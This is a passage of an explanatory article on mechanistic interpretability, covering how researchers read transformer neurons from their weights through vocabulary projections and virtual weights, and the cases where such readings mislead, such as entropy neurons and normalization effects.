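# Reading what transformer neurons do from their weights: vocabulary projections, virtual weights and where they mislead

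## Neurons, their weights and the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. It has a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The MLP consists of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the vector it receives, and adds a fixed vector to the model's running result in proportion to that number.

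Training sets a neuron's weights, which then stay the same whatever text the model runs on, so one can try to work out what the neuron does from its weights alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, do this in two main ways. They compare the neuron's weights with the vectors that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary, or they multiply the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one. Both methods depend on how the parts of a transformer connect.

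### The stream as a sum

The description that most of this work relies on comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the model keeps one vector, the residual stream. It begins as the embedding of the token at that position, which the model looks up in a table (some older models also add a vector for the position). Every attention head and every MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. No component replaces the vector, so after the last layer it is simply

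x_final = embedding + (sum of all attention head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs)

The same holds at any intermediate layer, except that the sums include only the components up to that point. What a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it.

An MLP's output breaks up further. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as a sum over neurons, in which each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed vector. For a plain neuron, as in GPT-2, the activation is

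a = g(r · x̂ + b)

and the neuron adds a times w to the stream. Here x̂ is the stream after a normalization step (more on this below), b is a constant, and g is an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The vector r is the neuron's read vector and w is its write vector. The dot product r · x̂ is large when the stream points roughly along r, so the neuron detects one fixed direction and writes along another. Only the amount varies from text to text. Some papers call r a "key" and w a "value", by analogy with looking something up in a memory.

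Most recent open models use a gated neuron instead, which has two read vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 such models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Leaving out constants, the activation is

a = Swish(r_gate · x̂) × (r_in · x̂), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. (The Gemma models use a similar curve, GeLU.) The first factor works as a gate and the second is linear, so a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation. Suppose r_gate · x̂ is 3 and r_in · x̂ is −2. Then Swish gives about 2.86, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its write vector from the stream. If r_gate · x̂ is −1 instead, Swish gives about −0.27, the activation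 is about 0.54, and the neuron adds about 0.54 times its write vector.

In a gated neuron, w alone therefore doesn't show whether the neuron will add w or subtract it. Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both r_in and w doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, so the sign of w is meaningful only together with the sign of r_in.

There is a more basic reason why a single weight vector is uninformative by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis: one could rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, all in the same way, and the model would behave exactly as before. So the 2,000th entry of a read vector has no meaning of its own. What a rotation leaves alone is the dot product between two vectors in the stream, and this is why all weight reading consists of comparing weights with other weights. Setting normalization aside for a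 moment, one can expand the neuron's input using the sum above:

r · x = r · embedding + Σ a_i (r · w_i) + (the attention heads' share)

The sum in the middle runs over all neurons in earlier layers. Their activations a_i depend on the text, but r · embedding is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary, and r · w_i is a fixed number for each earlier neuron, so one can compute both from the weights alone. The r · embedding values compare the neuron with the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues call the r · w_i values virtual weights, because they act like direct connections between components that may be many layers apart. The attention term expands in a similar way, except that each head first passes what it reads through its own matrices, and how much it reads from each position depends on the text.

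### Embedding and unembedding

The embedding matrix, W_E, is the table of token vectors at the bottom of the model, and the unembedding matrix, W_U, is at the top. Both have one row per token. Multiplying W_U by the final normalized stream gives the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. Only these two matrices link directions in the stream to specific tokens. Multiplying W_U by a write vector, or W_E by a read vector, gives a score for every token. This list of scores is called a vocabulary projection.

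Some models use the same matrix for W_E and W_U, which is called weight tying. Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the two matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, compared with about 9% in the 2.8-billion one. *Ministral 3* (2026) gives this as the reason for tying in its 3-billion model. GPT-2 and Gemma also tie the matrices. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists tied matrices for models of up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones for the 8-billion model. Pythia, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 keep them separate, though according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) the Llama 3.2 models tie them.

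Whether a model ties W_E and W_U makes a large difference to someone reading its weights. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's row in W_E with its row in W_U, in models that keep the two matrices separate. The mean cosine similarity was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so a token's two vectors are about as unrelated as two random directions. Even after the best linear map from one matrix to the other, the similarity rose only to 0.574 and 0.518. In these models, the direction for *cat* as the input token differs from the direction for *cat* as the predicted next token, and a neuron's read vector can match either one. In a tied model the two directions are the same, so a match with the row for *cat* doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the input or the prediction.

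Tying also affects the matrix that training produces. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied OLMo-1B training runs by aligning their matrices with a linear map. The tied matrix had a mean similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.525 with its embedding. Early in training, the learning signal from the output side is much stronger and pulls the shared matrix toward prediction. This bias shrank when they scaled up the signal from the input side, which is decent evidence that the imbalance causes it.

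### What normalization leaves behind

A transformer normalizes the residual stream vector before passing it to each attention layer and each MLP. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned constant β. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

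Most of this one can fold into the neighbouring weights, as Elhage and colleagues explain. Take the scale. Multiplying an entry of the stream by γ and then by the matching entry of r is the same as multiplying it once by their product, so one can put the product into the read vector and forget about γ. The constant β contributes r · β, which is the same number for every input, and it goes into the neuron's bias. Subtracting the mean amounts to removing one fixed direction from the space, and one can remove it from r instead. With r′ and b′ for the adjusted weights, a plain neuron becomes

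a = g(r′ · x / s(x) + b′)

where s(x) is the standard deviation of the stream's entries, or their root mean square. No folding gets rid of s(x), because it depends on everything in the stream at that position.

Normalization barely affects comparisons between neurons in the same layer, because it divides their inputs by the same number at a given position. Comparisons across layers are less reliable. If the stream is twice as large at layer 30 as at layer 10, the same write vector moves the input of a layer-30 neuron half as much as that of a layer-10 neuron. Elhage and colleagues concede that their method makes it hard to compare paths that run through different layers. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, say that in ordinary transformers a virtual weight describes an interaction only up to a rescaling that changes with the input. It is exact in the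 models they study, which have no normalization.

The model also normalizes the final stream before multiplying it by W_U, so vocabulary projections of write vectors carry the same unknown factor. At any one position, the factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the order of the list. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 normalizes after each block as well as before, so the size of what a neuron writes also depends on what the rest of its layer is writing at the same time.

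### Direct and total effects

A neuron affects the logits both directly and through later layers. The direct effect comes from its write vector w reaching W_U through the residual stream, without passing through later heads or MLPs. For any given token, it equals the neuron's activation times the dot product of w with that token's row of W_U, divided by the size of the final stream. Later heads and MLPs also read what the neuron wrote and change their own outputs in response. The total effect is the direct effect plus the effects of all these responses.

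A neuron's direct and total effects can differ widely. If a neuron directly raises the logit of *Paris* by 2 and a later layer lowers it by 1.5 in response, the total effect is 0.5. The weights w and W_U give only the direct effect, so researchers measure the total effect by running the model with and without the neuron's output and comparing the results. The two effects coincide (apart from the final normalization) only for neurons in the last MLP, because no later layer can respond to their output.

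### More concepts than dimensions

The residual stream has too few dimensions to give each neuron a direction to itself. If each neuron had one and stood for a single concept, reading weights would be fairly easy. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so those neurons' write vectors can't all be perpendicular.

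Models seem to store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works tolerably as long as few features are active at once. A related problem is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to or promote several unrelated concepts, so even a perfect account of a neuron's weights may be a jumble.

A common answer is to study units other than neurons. In dictionary learning, researchers train a second network to express the model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction, usually called a "feature", stands for one concept. A transcoder is a version of this for MLPs. It is a wide network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, with only a few units active at a time. These units have read and write vectors, as neurons do, so both methods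 of weight reading also apply to them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, for example, fits a transcoder with 4,096 features to a one-layer transformer whose residual stream has 256 dimensions. A transcoder never reproduces the MLP perfectly, and reading its weights misses whatever it gets wrong.

### Why read weights at all

Researchers usually study a neuron by running a lot of text through the model, collecting the passages where the neuron is most active, and looking for what they have in common. This works, but the result depends on the text. A neuron that responds to Hungarian legal prose, for example, will seem inactive on a corpus of English news. The weights are the same whatever the text, so they also cover inputs that nobody thought to try, which matters for finding rare behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes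 the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context, and weights are the natural place to look for one. Analysing them also takes little compute. Gerstner and Schütze sort every neuron in a model using a few cosine similarities per neuron, though they present this as a complement to methods based on activations.

Weights apply to every input the model could receive, including combinations that never occur. The drawback is that two components can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together.

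William_S, who worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, raised a different objection in a LessWrong thread that began in March 2023. He had discussed it with Logan Riggs of the research group EleutherAI, who had worked on the tuned lens. This method, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), learns a separate map from each layer's stream to the model's final prediction. These maps help, which suggests that the stream goes through something like a linear transformation as it passes through the layers. If so, William_S argued, streams at different layers are not directly comparable, which would interfere with comparing neurons to token embeddings and with computing virtual weights between layers. William_S also proposed using the learned maps to correct for the change.

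Even if this objection holds, a vector that a neuron adds at layer 5 is still part of the sum at layer 20, and its dot product with a read vector there is still its direct contribution, up to normalization. But if the layers in between re-encode the same information along other directions, that contribution could be a small and unrepresentative part of the neuron's effect. Projecting an early neuron's write vector through W_U, which fits the encoding at the end of the model, could then produce a list of irrelevant words. How well do a neuron's weights predict what it does in the running model, and when they mislead, how much of the error comes from this change of encoding?

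## What a neuron writes: projecting output weights onto the vocabulary

The vocabulary projection of a neuron's write vector w is W_U w. In GPT-2 small, W_U has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, and each token's score is the dot product of its row with w. Researchers sort the tokens by score and look at the top few dozen, and often the bottom few dozen.

### The computation step by step

Take a toy model with a two-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of W_U are (1, 0) for *cat*, (0.8, 0.6) for *dog* and (−0.6, 0.8) for *tax*, and the neuron's write vector is w = (2, 1). The scores are

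cat: 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2

dog: 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2

tax: −0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = −0.4

So the neuron promotes *dog* slightly more than *cat*, and both much more than *tax*. The neuron's activation and the size of the final stream rescale all three scores. Suppose both are 1 and the three logits were equal before the neuron wrote anything, so that each word had a probability of one third. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. After the neuron writes, the probabilities are 43% for *cat*, 53% for *dog* and 4% for *tax*.

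Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies each exponential and their total by e^c, so the factor cancels. Adding 100 to each score here, for example, would give 102, 102.2 and 99.6 and leave the probabilities unchanged. The 2 for *cat* therefore has no meaning by itself. The neuron multiplies the odds of *dog* against *tax* by e^2.6, or about 13, and the odds of *dog* against *cat* by e^0.2, or about 1.2.

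A token with a positive score can therefore still lose probability. If the model gives *dog* 98% and the other two tokens 1% each, this neuron lowers *cat* to about 0.8%, because *dog* has a higher score and starts with most of the probability.

The three rows in this example all have length 1. In a real model, row lengths differ, and a token with a very long row tends to get extreme scores from many neurons. Using the cosine between w and each row instead of the dot product avoids this.

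The list also leaves out the activation, so it doesn't show when or how strongly the neuron is active. In gated neurons the activation can be negative, and then the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list.

### From the logit lens to single neurons

The method began with the logit lens, which projects the whole residual stream onto the vocabulary. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist multiplied GPT-2's residual stream at intermediate layers by the unembedding, as if it were the final layer's stream. The resulting predictions were often sensible by the middle of the model, and they came closer to the final prediction layer by layer. The logit lens works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that it fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

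The stream is a sum, so one can apply the same lens to any term in it, and a neuron's term is its activation times w. Geva, Schuster and colleagues did this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), using a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They treat each neuron as a memory whose key matches some pattern in the text so far and whose value contains a prediction of what comes next.

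To test the keys separately from the values, they sampled 10 neurons per layer, ran every sentence in the training set through the model, and found the 25 partial sentences that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns in these partial sentences. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts that end with the same word. In layers 10 to 16 they were more often about a shared topic, such as television shows.

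"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" projected each value, the vector a neuron writes, onto the vocabulary and took the top token. If neurons do work as memories, this token should be the next word in the text that activates the neuron most. It almost never was in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% from layer 11 on. This is low, but a random guess from that model's vocabulary would be right about 0.0004% of the time, and requiring one exact word to match one exact text is a strict test.

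A neuron's top token matched the next token in the text more often when the neuron's projection was very peaked. Geva and colleagues took the 100 neurons whose top token had the highest probability, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token came next in at least one of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. The top token of one layer-15 neuron was *part*, and 92% of its 50 texts continued with that word, as in "owing in large part".

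The paper acknowledges that the method naively assumes all layers work in the same space as the output, and suggests that the lower layers may not, which could explain why the method failed there. Reading neurons one at a time can also mislead, because a typical text activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron in that layer. Despite these problems, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description.

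### Do the lists contain concepts?

Two years later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped the requirement that the projection match the next word. They call the dot product of w with a token's row the static score, and the activation that multiplies it the dynamic coefficient. The effect on a token's probability also depends on the other tokens' scores, as the *cat* example shows, so the paper's claim that the probability rises when the product of score and coefficient is positive and falls when it is negative is a little too simple.

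Their main experiment tested whether people could find patterns in the highest-scoring tokens. They sampled 10 neurons per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from the 12-layer GPT-2. For each neuron, graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens and noted any pattern that at least four tokens shared. For example, one GPT-2 neuron had *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda*, *burgers*, *bar* and *sushi* among its top tokens.

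In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to some concept, and in GPT-2, 37% did. Because people see patterns in almost any list of words, the students also annotated lists from random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. They assigned 22.7% and 16% of those tokens to a concept, so roughly two fifths of the raw rate is what careful annotators find in noise. The gap was proportionally wider for concepts that involve meaning rather than grammar. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the top tokens of real neurons fell under a semantic concept, compared with 4% for the random vectors, and in the Wikipedia model the random vectors produced none.

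The real figures could be underestimates. Each neuron took 8.5 minutes on average, and the students had only lists full of rare words and word fragments, with no context. Recognizing some patterns also requires unusual knowledge, such as which European villages are near rivers.

The students also annotated the combined outputs of whole MLP layers, which were much harder to interpret. Only 19.7% of top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 11.8% in GPT-2 belonged to a concept, excluding punctuation and very common words. This kind of reading therefore works better on single neurons than on whole layers.

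The 2022 results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones, because the two experiments measured different things. The students found concepts at every depth, covering 40% to 70% of top tokens in the layers of the Wikipedia model and 20% to 65% in those of GPT-2. The earlier experiment found almost no link in the lower layers between a neuron's projection and the word that came next. A list of drinks is coherent whether or not the neuron makes the model more likely to name a drink, and the students saw only the tokens, never the model's behaviour. Coherence shows that w is not a random direction relative to W_U, but not that the neuron has its effect through the direct path to the logits. In a model with tied matrices like GPT-2, an early neuron could have a coherent list because it writes information about the input for later layers to read.

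The same paper includes some evidence about behaviour. Geva and colleagues increased the weight of 10 neurons in GPT-2 that promoted suitable concepts, which made the generated text almost 50% less toxic.

They also examined how tokens reach the top of the ranking. They ran 2,000 texts through the Wikipedia model and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2, and looked at the 10 neurons in each layer that added the longest vectors to the stream. When an MLP layer in GPT-2 lifted the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stayed, these neurons gave that token an average score of 1.3, with scores ranging from −4.9 to 8.5. When the leading token in GPT-2 lost its place, its average score was 0.1, as would be expected if other tokens overtook it rather than if the neurons pushed it down. They concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens and only rarely by eliminating them. The pattern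 is much fainter in the Wikipedia model, where the averages were within 0.01 of zero in both cases.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Reading 30 tokens per neuron is slow, and it ignores the other 50,000 or so scores. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, instead sorted neurons by the shape of the whole distribution of scores. They used three standard statistics. With μ for the mean score and σ for the standard deviation,

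variance = average of (score − μ)²

skew = average of ((score − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((score − μ) / σ)⁴

Variance measures how much the neuron changes the scores relative to one another. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close together; a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Skew shows which side of the mean the extreme scores are on. Adding a constant to every score changes none of the three, which is desirable because it doesn't change the softmax output either.

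Suppose a neuron gives 10 tokens out of 1,000 a score of 1 and the others 0. The scores have a kurtosis of about 98, a skew of about 9.8 and a variance of about 0.01. This is a prediction neuron, which raises the scores of a small set of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. If the 10 tokens score −1 instead, the kurtosis and variance stay the same but the skew becomes −9.8, and it is a suppression neuron. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary into two large groups. With 500 tokens at 1 and 500 at −1, the variance is 1, about a hundred times larger than in the first two cases, while the kurtosis is 1 and the skew is zero.

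Gurnee and colleagues found clear examples of prediction, suppression and partition neurons in GPT-2 medium. One prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't, so it affects whether the next token starts a new word. They mainly studied universal neurons, the 1% to 5% that have a close counterpart in copies of the model trained from other random starting points. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons belonged to one of these three types.

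The types also vary with depth, in much the same way in all five copies of GPT-2 medium. Prediction neurons become common from about halfway through the model, then the balance shifts suddenly toward suppression neurons near the very end. GPT-2's tied matrices could have produced this pattern artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five untied Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results.

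MLPs in the late layers both promote and suppress tokens, which qualifies the earlier conclusion about promotion. This also fits the idea that the model first forms predictions and then makes them more or less confident.

Surprisingly, a neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. Many neurons promote years and many suppress them, and if their errors are partly independent, their sum could be a better estimate than any one of them. This is a reasonable guess. Whatever the explanation, it would be wrong to infer from a suppression neuron's token list that the neuron is active where years are out of place.

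Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested whether high kurtosis marks neurons that stand for one concept. They used neurons that Hong and colleagues had already linked to single concepts in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Removing these neurons makes the model worse at producing knowledge about the concept. The median one had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. In OLMo 2 7B, kurtosis also rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers, so high kurtosis is learned. The relationship is strong enough that Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis as a training objective for separating mixed neurons.

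However, kurtosis doesn't measure importance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The universal neurons in the early layers, where prediction neurons are uncommon, seemed to matter especially. Removing all the non-universal neurons changed little, which is surprising if universal neurons are such a small minority. Other groups should try to replicate this result.

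### Testing the lists against behaviour

To find out how well a projection describes a neuron's effect, one has to change the neuron's activation and see what happens. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, did this for thousands of MLP neurons and dictionary-learning features in four language models. A language model wrote a short description of each unit, based on one of three kinds of evidence:

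- the texts that activate the unit most;
- the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in its vocabulary projection;
- the tokens whose logits change most when one sets the unit to a high activation and runs the model on 32 random prompts.

The descriptions then had to pass two tests. For the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. A useless description of a neuron would pass about half the time.

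For the output test, the researchers set the unit to a high activation while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random units. They then gave a language model the description and the three sets of text, and it had to pick the set that the description matched. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the pass rates, in percent, for one group of units on each test.

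| Evidence for the description | Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, input test | Features of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, output test |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 85.6 | 49.2 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 56.5 |
| Measured token changes | 74.0 | 54.9 |

For every model and type of unit, descriptions based on activating texts captured what turns a unit on better than the two output-based methods did, but those methods better captured how the unit affects the model's output. Descriptions that combined all three usually did best on both tests.

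The projection did no worse than the measured changes on Gemma's residual stream features, even though it captures only the direct effect and the measurement captures the total effect. The margins of error were about 2 points either way. Either the later layers mostly leave these features unchanged, or the test is too noisy to detect the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy.

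Output scores were much lower for MLP units, reaching only 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. The researchers suggest that MLP layers change the stream gradually, so any single unit is hard to use for steering. The projection's scores on this test also improved with depth, in line with the match rates from 2020. A projection therefore gives some information about a unit's effect, but even with the best description of an MLP unit, a reader often can't pick out the text that the unit influenced. The test also used artificially high activations, which may not represent what the unit does in ordinary text.

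Sometimes the texts that activate a unit and the words its output promotes differ because each reflects only part of what the unit does. One feature is active mostly on sentences about business competition, and its output promotes words related to war. Together these suggest a feature for phrases like *trade war* and *bidding war*, which we couldn't infer from either one alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the text-based and projection-based descriptions of 100 features in Gemma 2 by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the projection gave a more general concept than the texts. The other 13% had no clear relation.

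Projections can also reveal inputs that activate a feature but are missing from a dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 that had never been active on a standard dataset. For each feature, they used its output-side tokens and descriptions to build 150 sentences and 1,450 token combinations. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9.1% of the MLP features. Most of the successes needed only a start-of-text marker and a single token, so they are probably better evidence about which words a feature responds to than about any complex concept.

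Some neurons have functions that no list of words can capture, such as tracking position in the text. For mixed neurons, splitting up the list doesn't necessarily help. Avrahamy and colleagues found that repeatedly removing the top tokens and treating each batch as a separate concept did no better than chance.

### Neurons with an almost empty projection

Vocabulary projection fails most clearly on neurons that seem, from their projections, to do nothing. Gurnee and colleagues found one among neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron should keep them only if they are useful. Neuron 945 in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium had the 15th-largest weights in the model, but the variance of its scores W_U w was the lowest of all. It adds almost the same amount to every token's logit, which leaves the softmax output almost unchanged, and no later layer can use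 what it writes.

The final normalization explains this. The logits are W_U x / s(x), where s(x) is the size of the final stream x. If a neuron writes along a direction that W_U maps to nearly zero, W_U x barely changes but s(x) grows, so all the logits shrink by about the same factor. Suppose the logits of three tokens are 6, 3 and 0, which gives probabilities of 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. A neuron that doubles s(x) turns the logits into 3, 1.5 and 0, which gives 79%, 17.5% and 3.9%. The order doesn't change, but the model is much less confident. Gurnee and colleagues called such units entropy neurons, because entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens.

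They tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at various values and comparing the results with those for 20 random neurons. Higher activations greatly increased the residual stream's size and the entropy but barely changed the rank of the correct token. They cautioned that setting an activation by hand doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on normal text, and that in some cases a higher activation lowered the entropy.

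Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, took up this problem and separated the two paths to the output. They started from the final stream x and replaced the neuron's activation a with its average ā over many texts, which gives

x′ = x + (ā − a) w

They then measured the average absolute change in the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, in two ways. The total effect uses the logits W_U x′ / s(x′), so the normalization can respond to the change. The direct effect uses W_U x′ / s(x), which keeps the scale at its original value. Both calculations also centre the stream, as LayerNorm requires. This use of "direct effect" is narrower than usual because it excludes the change in the final scale.

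The experiment used 25,600 tokens of web text and the last layer of GPT-2 small. For 100 random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and for some of them the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. A vocabulary projection treats the final scale as fixed, which leaves out little of the random neurons' effect but most of the entropy neurons' effect.

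A singular value decomposition of W_U splits the stream into perpendicular directions and orders them by how strongly W_U responds to each. In GPT-2 small, the response drops sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of the 768 directions. All six entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so directions after that point. Training has left a small part of the stream that the unembedding barely responds to, even though the model could have used it to tell tokens apart.

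The same kind of neuron appears in GPT-2 medium, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In GPT-2 small and Llama 2, Stolfo and colleagues found that the neurons with the largest share of their write vector in the ignored directions also acted most through the normalization. One can therefore find entropy neurons from weights by looking for a large w with a nearly flat projection, but not by the usual step of reading the top tokens.

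Stolfo and colleagues tested the effect of one entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in the last layer. They gave the model 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens, which makes the second half very easy to predict. When they capped the neuron during the repetition at its average activation from the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally makes the model's predictions less confident, which slightly increases the loss when a prediction is right but avoids a very large loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

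The same study describes token frequency neurons, whose projections mislead in another way. These neurons raise or lower every token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues varied its activation and found that higher values brought the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of words, although its scores suggest the opposite. They attribute this to the model predicting common words even more often than their frequency justifies, and the neuron correcting for it. The signs of the scores are right, but whether lowering common words brings predictions closer to their true frequencies depends on what the rest of the model already predicts.

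## What a neuron reads: input weights, and how they relate to output weights

A neuron's write vector shows at most what the neuron does once it is active. Which inputs activate it depends on its read vector r, and the simplest way to interpret r is to multiply it by the embedding matrix W_E. The product W_E r gives each token a score, the dot product of its embedding with r. When a token is the current input, its embedding pushes the neuron's activation up if its score is high and down if its score is negative.

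Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for *cat*, (0.8, 0.6) for *dog* and (−0.6, 0.8) for *tax*, and r = (2, −1). The scores are

cat: 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2

dog: 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1

tax: 2 × (−0.6) − 1 × 0.8 = −2

So the neuron seems to detect *cat*, and *dog* to a lesser extent. These scores measure exactly what the embedding contributes to the neuron's input, but they leave out everything else in the stream. Suppose the current token is *cat* and the attention heads have already added (−1.5, 0.5) to the stream. That addition changes r · x by 2 × (−1.5) − 1 × 0.5 = −3.5, which brings it to −1.5. A ReLU neuron with no bias is then inactive on *cat*, even though *cat* is its top-scoring token.

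The input to the first MLP is the token embedding plus the output of the first layer's attention heads and, in some models, a position vector. A neuron in layer 20 also receives the output of every neuron in earlier layers, so the embedding may be a small part of its input. By that layer, the residual stream also contains partial predictions of the next token, which W_E doesn't necessarily describe.

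### Projecting all the weights

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) proposed that all of a transformer's weight matrices can be read through its vocabulary, including the read vectors in any layer. The paper worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which ties W_E and W_U, so W can stand for both here.

Their argument starts from the logit lens. If h is the stream at some layer, W h is a list of token scores that people can often make sense of. Now take a matrix P that undoes W, so that P W is the identity matrix. Then

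r · h = rᵀ P W h = (Pᵀ r) · (W h)

The dot product between r and the stream therefore equals a dot product between two lists of token scores. If the list for h is meaningful, the other list, Pᵀ r, should be too.

The obvious choice for P is the pseudo-inverse of W, which makes the equation exact. Dar and colleagues instead used the transpose Wᵀ, which turns Pᵀ r into the simple projection W r. With the transpose, the equation holds (up to a constant) only if the token vectors spread out equally in all directions, which they don't. The reason for accepting this error is that people read only the highest of the 50,000 scores, so those have to contain most of the information.

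To compare the two choices, they drew 300 random vectors and computed the dot product of every pair, first from the vectors themselves and then from their token lists, keeping only the top 1,000 entries of each. The truncated results had a similarity of 0.83 to the true ones with the transpose, but only 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse did better with much longer lists. The exception was GPT-2 large, where the pseudo-inverse behaved erratically but seemed better at most lengths.

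The same substitution works for attention heads. A head's query-key matrix W_QK determines how much one position attends to another, and its value-output matrix W_VO determines what it writes after attending. The table lists all the projections, which ignore biases and normalization.

| Weights | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's write vector w | W w | One score per token |
| Neuron's read vector r | W r | One score per token |
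| Head's query-key matrix | W W_QK Wᵀ | One score per pair of tokens, for how strongly one attends to the other |
| Head's value-output matrix | W W_VO Wᵀ | One score per pair of tokens, for how much attending to one promotes the other |
| Single vectors within a head's matrices | W times the vector | One score per token |

With GPT-2's vocabulary, a table of token pairs has about 2.5 billion entries, so Dar and colleagues looked only at the top 50 pairs for heads they chose by hand. One head mostly links fragments of names to full names, such as *McC* to *McCain*.

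They then compared each neuron's read and write vectors. The two vectors' lists of top 100 tokens overlapped more than those of randomly paired vectors from the same layer. But only about 5% of neurons had an overlap of at least 15%, so for most neurons the write list is a poor substitute for the read list.

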